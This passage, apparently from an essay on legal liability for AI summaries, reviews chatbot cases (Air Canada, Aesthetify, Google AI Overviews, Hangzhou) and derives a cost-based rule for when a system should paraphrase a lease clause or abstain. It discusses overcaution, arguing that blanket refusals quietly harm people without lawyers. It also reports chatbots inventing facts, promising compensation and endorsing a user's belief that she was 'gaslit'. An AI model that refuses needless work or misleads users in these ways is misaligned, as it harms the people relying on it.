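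In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. In Canadian law this requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website.

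The law firm Lerners notes that Moffatt had not read the linked page. Rivers held that it was still reasonable to rely on the chatbot, since the airline had not explained why the page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another.

He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages are the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. They should have been $670.88, because the decision makes two $10 addition errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage.

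*Moffatt* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. In a note to a mailing list of legal academics, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, the document that contains its contract terms, but never supplied the relevant part. The tribunal therefore did not decide whether a term giving the written conditions priority would have defeated the claim. A company that supplied such a term might get a different result.

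Rivers awarded money without holding that the chatbot's words had changed the airline's terms. Money is a good substitute for a discount, but it would be harder to put a figure on a tenant's lost chance to end her lease.

### Later rulings on a company's own chatbot

The nearest later decision, which is much more thoroughly reasoned, came from the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany on 12 May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published the judgment. The case concerned Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose two directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Someone asked the chatbot on its website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The answer was yes, followed by an offer to book an appointment. Neither doctor had trained in that specialty, and later answers gave them specialist titles that do not exist.

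Aesthetify argued in its defence that a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's web pages and answers to common questions, and that these made no false claim about the directors. If that is right, the chatbot gave an unfaithful answer from accurate sources. The company also argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind the answer.

The court held that the chatbot's answers were Aesthetify's own commercial conduct, because the company had chosen to use the chatbot and could limit its replies. Aesthetify did so after the association's warning letter, adding an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the word "Facharzt" (medical specialist) and a filter to suppress that word in replies. The court thought the company could reasonably have done this before the launch, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications. In effect,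 it faulted the company for having no abstention rule for an obvious question. It did not decide whether a company is also liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

The judges ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. They did not have to decide whether a misled patient could recover her losses. They allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

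DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) interprets the Canadian and German decisions together as a sign that courts will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. The firm had found no similar US decision by June 2026. A California law, AB 316, already bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that the other side was partly at fault.

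### Rulings on third-party AI

A tenant is more likely to use a general chatbot or a search engine than her landlord's chatbot. Recent rulings against companies that provide general chatbots and search engines mostly concern false statements about people and businesses.

In Munich, two publishing companies sued Google over false claims in AI Overviews, the summaries it shows above search results. According to PPC Land's (2026) translation of the judgment, these included claims that one company lured customers into "subscription traps" and kept demanding money from people who had already paid. On 28 May 2026 the court, LG München I (2026), held that the overviews are Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protections for search engines and hosts. PPC Land explains that the judges based this on the overviews' own wording and on claims in them that appeared in none of the sources.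 The judges were also concerned that victims would otherwise have no remedy. Google is challenging the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

A Hamburg court reached a similar result after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, falsely stated that a German association received government funding, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In the United States, a court refused in July 2026 to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports. That ruling lets the case continue without deciding who is right.

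The false statements in these cases were all about the claimants themselves. A tenant who misses a deadline because she believed a wrong summary is in a different position, since she was harmed by acting on the summary and not by damage to her reputation. The closest case to hers is from China, and the user lost.

In June 2025 a man used a chatbot to look up a university, and it invented a campus. Sixth Tone reports that the chatbot repeated its answer when he objected. When he produced proof, it offered him compensation if the information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for nearly 10,000 yuan (about $1,400). The court held that a chatbot has no legal standing to make a promise on its provider's behalf. According to Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, the court also treated the chatbot as a service and not a product, so the provider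 is liable only if it was at fault. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) explains that the provider had taken reasonable care by using the industry's common methods to improve accuracy and by reminding users that answers might be wrong. Neither side appealed.

The Hangzhou and Hamm courts were dealing with different kinds of provider. Aesthetify knew its directors' qualifications and could foresee being asked about them. The company behind a general chatbot cannot check every answer about every university or lease. But a company that sells a tool for summarising leases knows quite well what its customers will ask, so a court might expect more of it than of a general chatbot's provider.

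### Who bears the tenant's loss

Suppose the tenant relies on the one-sentence summary of her lease, waits too long, and loses her right to end the lease early. If it runs for five years, she may owe rent for three more years, unless the landlord releases her or she finds someone to take over the lease.

If the sentence came from her landlord's chatbot, *Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment both help her. The landlord chose the tool, had the lease, and gains from the mistake. She would still have to prove her loss and show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable when she had a copy of the lease. A term in the lease saying that only the signed document counts would make her claim harder to win.

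A public body that explains the law is often better protected from liability for mistakes than a company that explains its own terms. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former US Navy welder who received a disability pension asked a Navy office how much he could earn without losing it. The office gave him the old rule, which Congress had changed. He took on extra work, earned too much under the new rule and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that wrong advice from an official could not entitle him to money that the statute did not allow. Someone who relies on an outdated official summary can therefore bear the entire loss, even if it came from the right office.

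Public bodies now give such answers through chatbots. In 2024 the news site The Markup tested New York City's chatbot for businesses and received the answer that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. City law forbids this. A landlord who followed the answer would have broken the law and denied a home to a tenant who had never seen the chatbot.

If the sentence came from a general chatbot, the tenant will probably bear the loss. She would have to show that the provider owed her a duty of care and breached it, and the provider would point to its warnings. Even if she had a good claim, suing might cost more than she could recover. Most wrong summaries will never reach a court, so the absence of judgments is poor evidence that they do little harm.

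### Legal problems without a lawyer

Most people who ask a chatbot about a lease would not otherwise have asked a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in its 2022 report *The Justice Gap* that low-income Americans received too little or no legal help for 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them.

Court records show the same shortage. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) collects figures on people who represent themselves in US courts. At least one person does so in about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases that reach state courts each year, and did so in 27% of federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019. In 2013, before New York City began to provide free lawyers to poor tenants, 98% of tenants in New York eviction cases had no lawyer.

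A system that replies "please consult a lawyer" helps these people very little. The harm does not appear in the system's error rate, and a tenant who never learns that she had a right to leave has no reason to complain. Developers therefore hear about wrong summaries far more often than about harmful refusals, which can make their systems too cautious.

Lou and Shin doubt that better models will help people without lawyers as much as developers hope. Legal benchmarks use questions that experts have already organized to include the relevant facts and omit the rest. People without legal training bury important facts in a long story, leave some out, or start from a mistaken belief about the law. The paper cites a study in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who did not know who wrote each draft, rated the lay drafts lower overall. Lou and Shin also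 altered questions from a law exam benchmark to imitate these problems, and three models performed worse. They warn that the gap between people with and without lawyers could widen, because lawyers will get more out of each new model.

Their argument applies less to summaries than to advice. A tenant who uploads her lease supplies a text that a professional probably drafted, so her own writing skills hardly affect it. The problem returns when she asks whether she herself can leave, because the answer depends on facts she may not think to mention, such as unpaid rent. She is also less able than a lawyer to notice a bad answer.

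### A London tenant and his rent

A recent case shows what a tenant can gain from AI. *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court* (Wilkins, 2026) retells a report by the local news publication London Centric about a man in south London, identified only as David, whose landlord wanted to raise his rent by £17.92 a month. David looked up the rents of similar flats on the property website Zoopla, then used an AI model to draft his case under the Renters' Rights Act, check his work and assemble the evidence. The tribunal rejected the increase, found that he was already paying too much, and cut his rent by about $279 (roughly £210) a month.

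The increase would have cost David about £215 a year, so paying a lawyer to fight it would have made little sense. If the AI had refused to help, he might well have paid the increase. It is impossible to know how much the AI contributed, because the tribunal had to decide what the flat would rent for on the open market, and David had found the comparable rents himself.

David's risk was also unusually small, because the tribunal can no longer set a rent above the landlord's proposal, according to Property118's *Rent increase challenge rules spark court backlog fears* (2026). If the AI had misread the act and David had lost, he would have wasted some time and paid the £17.92 he already faced. A mistake about a break clause is far more expensive. So a model with the same error rate can be worth using for a rent challenge but dangerous for a notice to leave.

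AI has also given wrong answers about the same act. The landlord law specialist Tessa Shepperson told LandlordZONE that she had received an AI answer that rent review increases were fine after 1 May, when the new rules took effect. According to government guidance reported in Property118's *Rent increase rules for landlords under the Renters' Rights Act*, the act does not permit rent review clauses. Shepperson knew enough to reject the answer, but a landlord who trusted it could demand an increase he had no right to, and a tenant who trusted it could pay.

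### Reading the original

A system that quotes the clause avoids both a wrong paraphrase and a bare refusal, but the reader must still read the clause. McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008) that an American internet user would need about 201 hours a year to read the privacy policies of the websites she visited. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers. They found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and that most of those shoppers read only a small part of it.

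A tenant has better reasons to read her lease than a shopper has to read a software licence, but she may still not understand it. In *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language* (2022), Martínez, Mollica and Gibson gave 184 people contract excerpts in two versions with the same content. One version had typical features of legal drafting, such as rare words and clauses inserted into the middle of other clauses, and the other did not. People understood and remembered less of the legal version, and the inserted clauses reduced recall the most. A later study by the same researchers found that lawyers also struggled with such drafting and considered the simpler contracts just as enforceable.

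Plainer wording does not help everyone, though. Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested simplified privacy notices in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016) and found little or no effect on what people understood or how much they were willing to reveal. The most likely explanation for the difference is how closely people read. Martínez and colleagues asked people to read a passage and answer questions about it, while someone faced with a privacy notice usually wants to get past it. A tenant who asks when she can leave is more like the readers in Martínez's study, so a plain answer should help her more than the simplified notices helped their readers.

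An older experiment by Masson and Waldron (1994) suggests that plain language has limits even for attentive readers. Redrafting contracts in plain language improved understanding, but many people still understood them poorly, partly because the legal rules conflicted with their own beliefs about the law. A plain summary may need to say outright that a common belief is wrong, such as the belief that moving out ends a tenant's duty to pay rent, and a quotation cannot do this.

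### What users make of AI explanations

Researchers have tested AI explanations of privacy policies more than AI explanations of leases. In *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025) built PRISMe, a browser extension that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate a website's privacy policy with a green, yellow or red smiley, list the main problems and answer questions in a chat. They gave it to 22 people in two German cities who didn't usually read privacy policies. Over about half an hour, the participants examined a news site and a payment service, compared four online bookshops, and then explored websites of their choice.

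All of them agreed the simpler language had made the policies much easier to understand, and all but two praised the quick overview. One said policies had never been relevant to her before and that she now felt she should pay more attention. This is a real benefit for people who otherwise read nothing, and they would not have had it if the system had abstained.

But the researchers also found problems in 60 of the 368 chat answers, or 16%. In 12 answers the model left out or ignored relevant information, and five contained hallucinations, one of which recommended a service that protected privacy less well. Another 12 repeated the policies' reassuring marketing language. Some of the omissions frustrated participants who were looking for specific details, but most people had not read the policy and could not have noticed what was missing. Their belief that they had understood the policy is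 therefore weak evidence of their understanding.

In a follow-up paper, *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026) reran the participants' questions on a version of the system that first searched the policy for relevant passages. The hallucinations disappeared, but some questions that went beyond the policy now received only the reply that it "does not provide sufficient context" for a reliable answer. The first version had answered more questions, though it invented some of the answers. Adding the search made the system safer but left some people without help.

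A larger survey, *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (Soneji, Panda and colleagues, 2025), has the same weakness as the PRISMe study. It asked 499 people in the United States to rate short statements from Terms of Service; Didn't Read, a volunteer project that condenses the terms of websites. Most reported, on a scale from 1 to 10, that they understood the statements, but the survey did not test whether they did. The tenant would probably also report that she fully understood the misleading summary of her break clause.

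Partial summaries can also mislead readers. Soneji and colleagues cite earlier work in which some readers of annotated privacy policies believed they understood the whole policy when they knew only the annotated sections. Similarly, if a system withholds its sentence about clause 14 and shows the rest, the tenant may think the summary is complete. The system should show her which clause it has left unexplained.

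### Whether readers check

A link to the clause or a warning may do little to limit the harm of a wrong summary. Moffatt had a link to the correct rule and did not open it, which seems to be typical. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside a Google AI summary in only 1% of the searches that produced one. These searches covered every subject, many of them trivial, so people may check more often when their home is at stake. Six of the 22 PRISMe participants asked for links to the relevant sections of the policy, which shows interest in checking but not how often they would check.

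Because so few people click the link, the system should print the clause next to its paraphrase. The tenant can then see "on the second anniversary" without clicking. A link is still useful to an adviser who reviews the answer later.

General warnings have not persuaded every court. Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and will check what they are told. The Hamm judges disagreed that this was general experience, and said many consumers particularly trust a computer's answers because they think machines err less than people. They added that a company that expected its customers to distrust the chatbot would hardly have installed one. The judges cited no studies for their claim about trust, but an experiment on legal advice points the same way. In *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025), people who did not know whether advice came from a lawyer or a language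 model were more willing to act on the model's advice.

More specific warnings can work. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search tool. When the tool's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, though some still followed wrong answers. A notice at the bottom of every page that AI can make mistakes doesn't show readers which answers to doubt, as these phrases do, and people soon stop noticing it.

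In the Hangzhou case, the provider's warnings helped it avoid liability. If readers ignore a standing warning but courts count it in the provider's favor, the warning shifts the loss from the provider to the reader without reducing the number of wrong decisions.

### Plain language and its critics

Governments were simplifying the law for the public long before language models existed. In *Simplexity* (2017), the tax scholars Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky study the guides that the US Internal Revenue Service writes for taxpayers. They use "simplexity" to mean explanations that make the law look simple without simplifying the law itself. They found that the guides often present a contested question as a clear rule, add the agency's own interpretation, or leave out exceptions. A language model makes the same errors when it picks one reading of an ambiguous clause or drops a proviso.

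A simplified guide to tax law sometimes favours the government and sometimes the taxpayer. When it favours the government, people with advisers learn that the law may be more favourable to them than the guide, while people who rely on the free guide pay according to it. Courts apply the statute, not the guide, so a taxpayer who follows a mistaken guide can still owe the tax.

The first argument for plain language is that few people can use the tax code itself. Blank and Osofsky accept that simple guides make the law easier to understand and help the IRS collect tax. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write clearly when they explain benefits, services and taxes, but it does not cover regulations, so the rules themselves can stay hard to read.

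Simplifying the binding text would remove the conflict, since readers would no longer need a separate summary. The experiments by Martínez and colleagues suggest that much legal drafting could be simpler without losing content. But a tenant cannot redraft a lease she has already signed, and some rules are complicated because they cover complicated situations.

Official guides are, however, easier to check and correct than AI summaries. The IRS publishes one text for everyone, so scholars like Blank and Osofsky can compare it with the law, and the agency can correct a mistake for all readers at once. A chatbot writes a new summary for each tenant, who is usually the only person to read it.

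## When abstaining is the better choice

A system should withhold a paraphrase if the reader would be better off, on average, with the fallback. Let p be the chance that the paraphrase is materially wrong, meaning it would mislead the reader about a right or duty. Let B be the benefit of a correct paraphrase, L the loss from a wrong one, and F the value of the fallback. B, L and F must be in the same unit, such as pounds or a rough score, where zero means the reader gets nothing.

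### The release rule

On average, a released paraphrase is worth (1 − p)B − pL to the reader. The system should release it only if this is more than the fallback is worth:

(1 − p)B − pL > F

Solving for p gives the highest chance of error that the system should accept:

p < (B − F) / (B + L)

Suppose a wrong paraphrase does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, so B = 1 and L = 10. If the only alternative is silence (F = 0), the limit is 1/11, or about 9%. If the alternative is a quotation that gives the reader 60% of the benefit (F = 0.6), the limit is 0.4/11, or about 4%. A better fallback lowers the limit, so the system should abstain more often.

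The idea comes from C. K. Chow's work on pattern recognition. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with deriving the best rule for a fixed abstention penalty in 1957. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. Compared with a right paraphrase, a wrong one leaves the reader worse off by B + L, and an abstention leaves her worse off by B − F. Chow's rule is therefore to abstain when p(B + L) is greater than B − F, which gives the same limit.

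A system only has to determine whether p is above or below the limit. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so the program should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 80%. It should answer whether that probability is 88% or 96%. A checker's confidence scores therefore need to be most accurate near the limit.

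The harm from each kind of error is harder to establish. Demir scored combinations of models by adding up unnecessary reviews and wrong citations, counting each wrong citation k times as much as an unnecessary review. Demir knew of no empirical estimate of k for legal research and used 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations. In the symbols used here, k is (L + F)/(B − F) and the limit on p is 1/(1 + k), so Demir's three values correspond to limits of 50%, 17% and 9%. With the useful quotation as the fallback, k is 26.5, because the reader then loses so little from an unnecessary abstention.

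A developer who can't quantify these costs could choose a target error rate instead. Franc and colleagues proved that the best policy is still a cutoff on the risk of each case, but the cutoff can be much higher than the target. Suppose a system drafts 100 claims, of which 50 have a 1% chance of being wrong, 30 have a 5% chance and 20 have a 12% chance. With a target of 4% among released claims, it can release the first 80 and 15 of the riskiest 20, because the safer claims bring down the average. A tenant whose break clause is described in one of those 15 would still face a 12% chance that the description is wrong. With a limit of 9% on each claim, the system would release none of the riskiest 20.

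### The argument for abstaining

The case for withholding paraphrases of binding texts has four premises:

1. The original wording carries the legal force.
2. Readers act on the summary without checking it.
3. Checks cannot rule out a material error.
4. The fallback leaves the reader better off than the risk does.

The text is legally binding and readers rely on the summary without checking it, so the loss from an error, L, is large. Checks on the summary are imperfect, so the probability of an error, p, stays above zero. The premise about the fallback restates the release rule in words, so most of the dispute is about that premise.

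#### Legal force

When an ordinary summary differs from the lease, the landlord can hold the tenant to the lease. This risk remains even though some summaries are binding, such as the ones that European broadband providers have to supply. It also remains even though courts enforce what a clause means, so that a tenant who can recite clause 9 but doesn't understand it has gained nothing.

A pending Illinois case illustrates this, though it concerns advice rather than a summary. According to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), the insurer alleges that Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim and that her lawyer later reminded her that the release she had signed barred her from reopening it. She allegedly showed ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether she had been "gaslit", and it said yes. She then dismissed her lawyers and made more than 60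 court filings with its help. If the allegations are true, the release still bound her despite ChatGPT's answer.

If a provider promised to compensate the reader for 80% of her loss from a mistake, L would fall from 10 to 2, and the highest chance of error at which a paraphrase is still better than a useful quotation would rise from about 4% to 13%.

#### Reliance without checking

If a system prints the clause beside the paraphrase, a careful reader will notice some errors. If readers catch a share c of the errors in time and then get the value of the quotation, the limit becomes (B − F)/(B + (1 − c)L − cF). With B = 1, L = 10 and F = 0.6, the limit is about 4% if readers catch no errors, 7% if they catch half and 27% if they catch nine in ten. Printing the clause therefore makes a large difference only for readers who check nearly everything, and the evidence on links and fine print suggests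 that few members of the public do.

Lawyers should check more, but they don't always. Demir cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. In one October case, the person who wrote the filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tracker includes people without lawyers and leaves out everyone who checked properly, so it doesn't show how often lawyers fail to check.

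#### Imperfect checks

The release rule requires only a comparison between p, the probability of a material error, and the limit. The premise as worded is too strict, because nobody, including lawyers, can rule out a material error. If certainty were the standard, the government would have to stop publishing explanatory notes.

The checker from the earlier calculation catches 90% of wrong claims and flags 5% of right ones. When 5% of all claims are wrong, about 49% of the claims it flags are wrong, far above the limit of about 4% that applies when the alternative is a useful quotation. Only 0.55% of the claims it passes are wrong, well below that limit. For a claim that has passed, quotation is the better choice only if L is more than about 72 times B. As models and checkers improve, abstaining will therefore be the better choice mainly for clauses where a mistake would be ruinous and clauses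 that are themselves unclear.

But 0.55% is an average and may not hold for an unusual clause. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs poorly when the probability estimates are badly off and proposed separate thresholds for different classes.

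Suppose a paraphrase has a 1% chance of being wrong for an ordinary lease and 30% for an unusual one, and one lease in ten is unusual. The average is 3.9%, slightly above the 3.6% limit that applies when the alternative is a useful quotation. The system should therefore withhold every paraphrase unless it can tell the two kinds of lease apart, in which case it should release the nine in ten that cover ordinary leases.

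#### The value of the fallback

This is the weakest premise, because a tenant can misread a quotation too. Suppose 80% of readers understand the quoted clause, 2% are misled as badly as they would be by a wrong paraphrase, and the rest give up. The quotation is then worth 0.8 − 0.02 × 10, which is the 0.6 assumed above. If only 60% understand it and 10% misread it, it is worth −0.4, and the reader would be better off with nothing.

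If the system abstains, the reader may also turn to another source. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people representing themselves. If a tenant would otherwise ask another chatbot, F is the value of that chatbot's answer. B and L then cancel out, and the system should release its paraphrase whenever that paraphrase is less likely to be wrong than the other chatbot's answer. Critics of the American Bar Association (ABA) have similar worries about access. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 sets out lawyers' duties when they use generative AI, and LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* argues that the ABA's policy is too restrictive and can reduce access to affordable legal services.

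This objection rules out a general policy of refusing to paraphrase. It is weaker against withholding one doubtful claim, since the tenant still gets the rest of the summary and can see which clause needs attention. She is also less likely to go elsewhere if the fallback identifies what is missing or puts her in touch with an adviser who is free. And if every provider set its limit by its competitors' error rates, they would all end up with the standard of the least careful chatbot.

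### Five contrasting cases

The values in this table are illustrative, with B set at 1. The lawyer's limit is based on the assumption that she catches nine errors in ten.

| Text and reader | L | F | Highest acceptable p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease break clause, tenant | 100 | 0.6 | 0.4% |
| Criminal prohibition, member of the public | 500 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Insurance exclusion with two readings, customer | 20 | 0.7 | 1.4% |
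| Routine website term, visitor | 2 | 0.05 | 32% |
| Long contract, lawyer's first look | 10 | 0.6 | 27% |

#### The lease break clause

Suppose a correct paraphrase saves the tenant £100 in advice. If her rent is £900 a month and she misses the break date, she could owe £32,400 over the next three years. Even if she found someone to take over the lease and lost only £10,000, the loss would be 100 times the benefit. A claim that has passed the checker still has a 0.55% chance of being wrong, which is above the limit.

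The system can explain to the tenant in plain words that clause 9 lets her end the lease early and that clause 14 then charges her three months' rent. It should quote the words that set the date, the notice and the rent condition. If she and the landlord disagree about arrears, it should refer her to an adviser, because her right to leave may depend on who is correct.

The direction of an error matters too. If the system gives a notice deadline that is a week too early, the reader loses very little, but if the deadline is a day too late, they may lose the whole right.

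#### The criminal prohibition

The system could safely paraphrase the English lockdown ban on leaving home, as long as it mentioned the exception for reasonable excuses in the same sentence. It should quote the list of excuses in full. The regulations introduced that list with "includes", so other excuses could count. A paraphrase that presented the list as complete would make lawful journeys look like crimes.

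An error the other way could lead someone to commit an offence, and English courts don't generally accept ignorance of the law as a defence. Anyone who asks whether a particular journey is legal, or who already faces a charge, needs a lawyer. If the deadline for a plea or a fine is close, the system should still quote the date from the notice.

#### The insurance exclusion

An invented insurance exclusion reads, "We do not cover theft from a shed or a garage that was left unlocked." The phrase "that was left unlocked" may describe both buildings or only the garage. The policy covers theft from a locked shed if the phrase describes both, but never covers theft from a shed if it describes only the garage.

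The system can release "You aren't covered if you leave your shed or garage unlocked" because it is true on either reading. It should not add that a locked shed is covered. Even if the model assigns an 80% probability to a court agreeing, the 20% chance of error is far above the limit, and comparing the summary with the policy will not reduce it. For the locked shed, the system should quote the exclusion and give both readings.

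Before a theft, the customer can ask the insurer to confirm the cover in writing. After a theft, the system should refer her to an adviser and not suggest that she has no claim, because many courts resolve real doubts about what a consumer policy means against the insurer.

#### The routine website term

A term that lets a shop change its website's layout has little effect on anyone's rights. Hardly any visitors will read the original, so a quotation is of almost no use to them, and the system can paraphrase freely.

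The same page may contain a term that renews a subscription automatically or takes away the customer's right to sue. Such a term isn't routine, so the system should quote the renewal date, the price and any right the customer gives up. The limit should therefore depend on the clause, not the type of document.

#### The lawyer's first look

A lawyer may want a summary of a 200-page contract to decide what to read first. The system can paraphrase the whole contract, with a clause number beside each claim, because she will read the important clauses before she advises anyone. It should quote the wording she intends to rely on.

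The reader is less likely to catch an omission, because she may never open a clause that the summary leaves out. The system should therefore list every clause, even if some get only a heading. The 27% limit also applies only if she checks the summary. If she runs out of time and sends it to her client unchecked, the 4% limit for readers who check nothing applies instead.

### Who should set the limit

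The provider knows most about p because it can sample its system's output and have lawyers check it. But its gains and losses differ from the reader's. If it expects a court to excuse its mistakes, as the Hangzhou court excused the invented campus, it will tend to release too much, because an error does it little harm and a refusal may lose it a customer. A provider that expects to be sued for mistakes will tend to release too little, since a reader can hardly sue over an answer she never received.

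Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using a tool, not its vendor, should decide when the tool abstains, because someone drafting a first motion alone and a firm filing an appeal have different stakes. To decide well, they need to know how often the tool answers wrongly and how often it declines unnecessarily.

Professional rules already put part of this responsibility on lawyers. Under the ABA's opinion, how much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. California may go further. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* describes an August 2025 letter from the state's supreme court, after which a committee drafted changes to the ethics rules. One proposed comment would have lawyers independently review and verify any output they use in representing a client, according to the ABA Journal's *California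 bar proposes first AI specific changes to ethics rules*. A rule like this makes a high limit on p easier to defend when the reader is a lawyer, but a tenant has neither legal training nor a duty to verify.

The tenant knows things the provider doesn't, such as whether she is about to send a notice or is only curious. Zong and colleagues give the example of an injured person asking about a filing deadline. They suggest that an answer from a friend with relevant experience is more reasonable if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. Both facts lower the value of a referral in the release rule. A system could ask the tenant whether she plans to act on the answer soon and whether she has someone to advise her. It should not ask her to choose an error rate, because she has no good way to judge one. A reader also can't accept a risk on behalf of other people, which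 is what a landlord would be doing to tenants by relying on a doubtful summary of housing law.

Regulators can set minimum standards for the most harmful errors. The SRA, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, did something like this in 2025 when it authorised Garfield.Law, a firm whose AI system helps businesses recover debts through the small claims court. The system can't propose case law, because the SRA considers this a high-risk area for hallucinations. This amounts to an abstention rule for a whole category of answers, regardless of any confidence score. The system also takes a step only when the client approves, and named solicitors are accountable for its output.

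A broader rule can do more harm. The New York State Senate's *S7263* (2025), a bill still in committee in July 2026, would make businesses liable for damage caused by chatbots that act as licensed professionals. It covers any "substantive response" that would count as unauthorised legal practice if a person gave it. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that a disclaimer that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and legal practice begins. Providers would have to guess too, and might stop explaining leases altogether, even if their summaries were accurate.

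A single limit for all readers is hard to defend, even if a regulator sets it carefully. With B = 1 and L = 10, a paraphrase with a 5% chance of being wrong is worth 0.45. A tenant who can understand the quoted clause, worth 0.6 to her, is better off without the paraphrase, but a tenant who would otherwise get nothing is better off with it. Professional bodies already treat some users differently. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) have separate guidelines for lawyers' verification of AI-assisted work and for public-facing AI systems. For legal aid groups, the association's *New Guidelines for Using AI To Aid Civil Legal Service Organizations* recommend starting with lower-risk internal tasks such as research and drafting.

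Separate limits would give the riskiest paraphrases to the people with the least help. That may still be better for them than nothing, but a provider could exploit the rule by offering a poor fallback and arguing that its readers have no good alternative. A regulator should therefore calculate F from the best fallback the provider could reasonably offer. If the provider could quote the clause with its definitions, or pay for an adviser to answer questions about break dates, F should not be based on the low value of a bare refusal.
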